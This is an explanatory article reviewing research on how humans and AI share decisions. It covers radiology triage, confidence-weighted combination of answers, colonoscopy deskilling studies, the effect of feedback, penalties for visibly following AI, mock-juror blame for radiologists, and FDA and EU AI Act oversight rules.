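Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to work out who should read it: the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They priced a human reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that may be pneumonia, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should read about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the prediction with their own reading correctly, they should see it much more often.

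This policy has not been tried in practice. Radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the ones the AI was unsure about, and the best split would change with a newer AI. Also, 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI's predictions. Training radiologists to allow for the overlap might help more than hiding the predictions, but the experiment did not test that.

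### Weighting each answer by confidence

The hybrid confirmation tree counts a hesitant answer the same as a certain one. Another approach combines the human and AI answers mathematically, giving more weight to the more confident answer, and doesn't need a second person.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, do this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. For a choice between pneumonia and no pneumonia, it works like this:

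log odds of pneumonia = β₀ + β₁ × (person's signed confidence) + β₂ × (AI's signed confidence)

Confidence is positive for an answer of "pneumonia" and negative for "no pneumonia". The β values are estimated from earlier cases with known answers, and reflect how accurate each party is and how closely its confidence tracks its accuracy. Suppose β₀ is 0, β₁ is 0.02 and β₂ is 0.03. A radiologist who is 80 out of 100 sure of pneumonia contributes 1.6, and an AI that is 40 out of 100 sure of the opposite contributes −1.2. The total is 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of pneumonia of about 60%, so the combined answer is "pneumonia". If the AI had also been 80 out of 100 sure, the combined answer would have been "no pneumonia", because the AI's confidence has a larger weight.

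Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One abstract in each pair was real, and GPT-4 had altered the results in the other. Experts and three versions of Llama 2, an older language model from Meta, each tried to pick the real one. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert's judgement improved the accuracy of every model and every combination of models. Adding an expert to a model also helped more than adding another model, because the same pairs tended to be difficult for all the models.

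*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022) had earlier found something similar with images. Combining one person's judgements with those of a less accurate AI could work better than combining two people's, as long as the person and the AI made different mistakes. A partner's value therefore depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as how many.

Confidence was not always useful. When Yáñez and colleagues removed it from the neuroscience task, adding an expert no longer reliably helped. In a second task, with distorted photographs, removing confidence made no difference to human-AI teams. The image classifiers gave high probabilities to almost everything, so their confidence carried little information.

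The neuroscience task was also favourable to combining judgements, because Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models and questions for which the gap between experts and AI was small. When one partner is much better, the other has little to add. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* covers a case where the gap was larger. It combined the answers of online participants with those of GPT-5-mini, a small and now older OpenAI model, on questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. The simplest rule used the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was above a threshold and the participants' answer otherwise.

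On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Combining their answers raised accuracy to only 69.3%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78%. The rules used to combine the answers could not identify those questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. However, some questions came from tests written to challenge specialists, who would probably have caught more of the AI's mistakes.

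## How does the workflow affect skill, reputation and legal blame?

Most experiments on AI advice last a single session and measure how many cases people get right, so they miss longer-term effects. A radiologist who uses pneumonia software every day may become better or worse at reading films without it. Managers may see how often the radiologist followed the software, and a jury may later hear that the radiologist dismissed one of its flags.

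### Detection without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can erode doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the live video, so this was an AI-first workflow. It was on for some days and off for others.

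The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The likely range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

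Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the clinics to see more patients, and they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier or more tired doctors may have missed more. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may instead have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

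The results with the AI switched on are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points. Something that affected every patient, such as the heavier workload, may therefore have lowered detection both with and without AI.

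A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After they stopped using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
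| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. The Norwegian trial could have missed a small loss of skill, but a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% in Poland, while the likely range for the change in odds in Norway extended only to a 24% fall for experienced doctors and a 21% fall for the others. However, the Norwegian measure left out polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors missed more of those.

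The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. Doctors who are used to the marks may look less carefully on a day without them, then start looking carefully again once the marks are gone for good. Even a temporary decline would matter to a hospital whose software is sometimes unavailable.

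Neither study compared workflows, so neither shows whether judging first protects skill. It plausibly does, because a radiologist who reads every film before seeing the flag keeps practising. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as an early signal, because it comes from a single study whose design doesn't rule out other explanations.

AI assistance may do more harm to people who are still learning a skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that would supply the answer on request. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning. Those who had used it did worse on the final three problems and were less persistent than those who had worked alone throughout.

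People's scores with AI can overstate how well they would do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who never asked for AI help improved substantially with practice. Those who did ask performed better with the AI than they later did without it. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of the difference between the groups may come from differences between the people who wanted help and those who didn't.

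### Why the hundredth case differs from the first

A doctor may use an AI differently after a year than on the first day. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. It proposes measuring four separate effects. The table illustrates them with the share of films a made-up radiologist would read correctly.

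| | With AI today | Without AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used AI before | 78% | 70% |
| Has used AI for a year | 74% | 66% |

- The *immediate effect* is what AI does for someone who has never used it: 78 − 70 = +8 points.
- The *habituation effect* is how a year of use changes performance with AI: 74 − 78 = −4 points.
- The *global effect* compares a year with AI to a year without it: 74 − 70 = +4 points. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
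- The *skilling effect* is how a year of use changes performance without AI: 66 − 70 = −4 points. A negative number means deskilling.

A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know the global effect. A one-session experiment mostly measures the immediate effect, which here is twice as large as the global one. Testing experienced users with the software on for some films and off for others would not solve the problem. They would score 74% with it and 66% without it, again a benefit of eight points, because the year with AI has also lowered their unaided score.

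Budzyń and colleagues suspect this has happened in trials of AI for colonoscopy. After the Polish clinics introduced the software, the detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with it than without it, but both rates were lower than the rate before the clinics introduced it.

Habituation could also change which workflow is better. Radiologists who must diagnose before seeing the AI's advice might grow careless about their first answers, or they might learn from their disagreements with the AI if it is usually right. Almost none of the experiments on order lasted long enough to show which happens.

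Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning doctors to groups that have AI throughout, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times. Comparing these groups separates the four effects. Each comparison uses only some of the doctors, so the trial needs more of them.

### Learning when to follow advice

People who use an AI repeatedly can also learn when it is reliable, if they find out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that researchers have underestimated human-AI teams by giving people so little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people working with AI usually do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no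 practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people were given the right answer after each case.

The table shows how far the human-AI team was above or below the better of the two alone, in standard deviations.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Results where the AI explained its advice | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Neither figure in the top row is clearly different from zero, so that evidence is tentative. The contrast in the bottom row is stronger, although only 24 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

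Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people check the AI's reliability. Suppose the heat map for a pneumonia flag sometimes highlights a pacemaker instead of the lung. A radiologist who learns that those flags were wrong can ignore the next one, but without that feedback, the radiologist may take the heat map as a reason to believe the flag.

This comparison is between papers, none of which randomly varied whether people received feedback. The experiments with feedback may have used tasks that were easier to learn. There are also counterexamples. Explanations did not significantly help participants in Bansal and colleagues' study even with feedback, and feedback did not help participants in Green and Chen's.

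Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn little from feedback that is noisy or late. Much of the feedback in medicine is both, and it is also one-sided. A biopsy eventually shows whether a radiologist's suspicion was right, but if the radiologist clears a patient, a missed cancer may not come to light for years, if at all.

Even on a test of what people have learned, a higher score can reflect a greater readiness to give one answer rather than more skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which 289 medical students made simulated diagnoses with different kinds of AI support. One group learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Cabitza and Vicente concluded that what students learned depended on the support they received. But in the later test, "positive" was the right answer to all 30 cases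 that followed a hidden diagnostic rule, so students could have scored higher just by saying "positive" more often.

### When an evaluator can see who followed the AI

A human-first workflow lets a manager count how often each person switched to the AI's answer. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people follow an AI less when someone is counting how often they follow it.

Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images, a task similar to the one in Tejeda and colleagues' study. They worked human-first, with an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time. They also knew that a human resources specialist would later score them, and that the scores would guide who got a second job at double the pay. Some knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also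 see how often they had switched answers.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers that were right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also got no better at choosing when to switch. They just became less willing to follow the AI, which lowered their accuracy because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with them. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points and switching by 4.3 points, so they lost about 0.6 right answers for each switch they avoided.

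The workers had little obvious reason to worry, because they knew the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist had heard about their strong track record did not help.

Yet the workers did mark each other down for using AI, as they had feared. Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, with a bonus that depended on their eventual partner's accuracy. They still treated three extra switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer.

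Almog's model shows how such a penalty distorts decisions. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's accuracy, κ (kappa). If each switch carries a penalty λ (lambda), measured in right answers, the rule becomes:

switch if confidence in own answer ≤ κ − λ

With κ at 0.85 and λ at about a third, the cut-off falls to about 0.52. A worker who is 60% sure would then keep their own answer, even though the AI's answer is more likely to be right. If managers instead rewarded AI use, λ would be negative, and workers would follow the AI even when they had good reason to trust themselves.

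Almog also investigated what workers thought their switching would reveal. Workers chose whether their public feedback would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also show whether they used AI more than average, the share choosing confidence more than doubled. But Almog had reminded these workers that heavy AI use might concern employers, which may have influenced their choice. The reminder came after the image task, so it cannot explain why they switched less.

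### Who gets the blame for a missed bleed

The workers in Almog's study worried about looking too dependent on AI. A radiologist facing a lawsuit may instead be hurt by having relied on it too little, because jurors seem to judge doctors more harshly for overruling an AI that was right.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned about its error rates. AZmed's *ai radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology AI, gives some of the exact figures. The table covers the brain bleed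 case.

| What the mock jurors read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| The AI flagged it, and jurors learned that half of its flags are false alarms | 49% |

Knowing the error rates made jurors more lenient whether or not the AI had found the bleed. This is reasonable, since dismissing a flag looks less careless if half of all flags are wrong. Even good software can have that proportion of false alarms when the condition is rare. If 5% of patients have a bleed, and the AI catches 90% of bleeds but wrongly flags 5% of the other scans, about half of its flags will be false.

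The order of the readings may also matter to jurors. In a 2026 experiment in *Nature Health*, Bernstein and colleagues told 282 people about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. The radiologist had to rule out a brain bleed before the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug left the patient with irreversible brain damage.

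Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the two versions of the story. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice. With groups of this size, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

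The 53% is close to the 56% who sided against a radiologist who did not use AI, so reading the scan first seems to remove most of the extra blame for overruling a correct AI. However, the radiologist in that version also read the scan twice, and jurors may have given credit for the second reading rather than for reading the scan before seeing the AI's result. The experiment had no version with two readings after the AI's result. It also did not test a case in which the AI missed the bleed.

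Both experiments measured how laypeople judged short written stories, not how courts decide cases. Real jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. So the percentages are more useful for comparing workflows than for predicting a verdict.

Fear of blame could still affect how doctors work. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary follow-up. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an older experiment with 2,000 American adults, found that people judged physicians less liable when the physicians had accepted an AI's advice. A human-first workflow may reduce this pressure by leaving a record that the doctor examined the case independently. However, the second reading makes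 each case take longer, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026).

### Second readers and automation bias in law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once required a human-first workflow for software that looks for breast cancer. It approved the first such system in 1998 as a "second reader", which meant the radiologist had to read the mammogram unaided, then turn on the software's marks and look again at the marked areas. The radiologist was not supposed to drop a suspicion just because the software had not marked that area.

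This rule was stricter than the human-first workflows in most experiments, because the software could add findings but not remove them. The software could help a radiologist who had overlooked a tumour, but not one who was worried about a harmless shadow. The rule therefore protected patients from the software's misses but risked more false alarms.

The second look also took time, which became a bigger problem with tomosynthesis, a kind of mammogram that produces many image slices of each breast. In 2017, the FDA approved software for tomosynthesis as a "concurrent reader", with its marks available from the start, and other concurrent systems followed. In 2020, the FDA moved this kind of detection software to a lower risk class. The rules for that class do not set one reading order for all products, but the maker must describe the intended reading protocol in the labelling.

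The European Union's AI Act is more general. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that assess whether people can repay a loan or are likely to reoffend, as well as most diagnostic software. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

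Article 14 does not require a provisional judgement or specify when advice should appear. A developer could try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning or a training course, but knowing about a bias does not necessarily prevent it. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

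These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems in August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the human oversight duties to 2 December 2027 without changing them. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Under the original Act, these would include most diagnostic software, because it counts as a medical device. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time.
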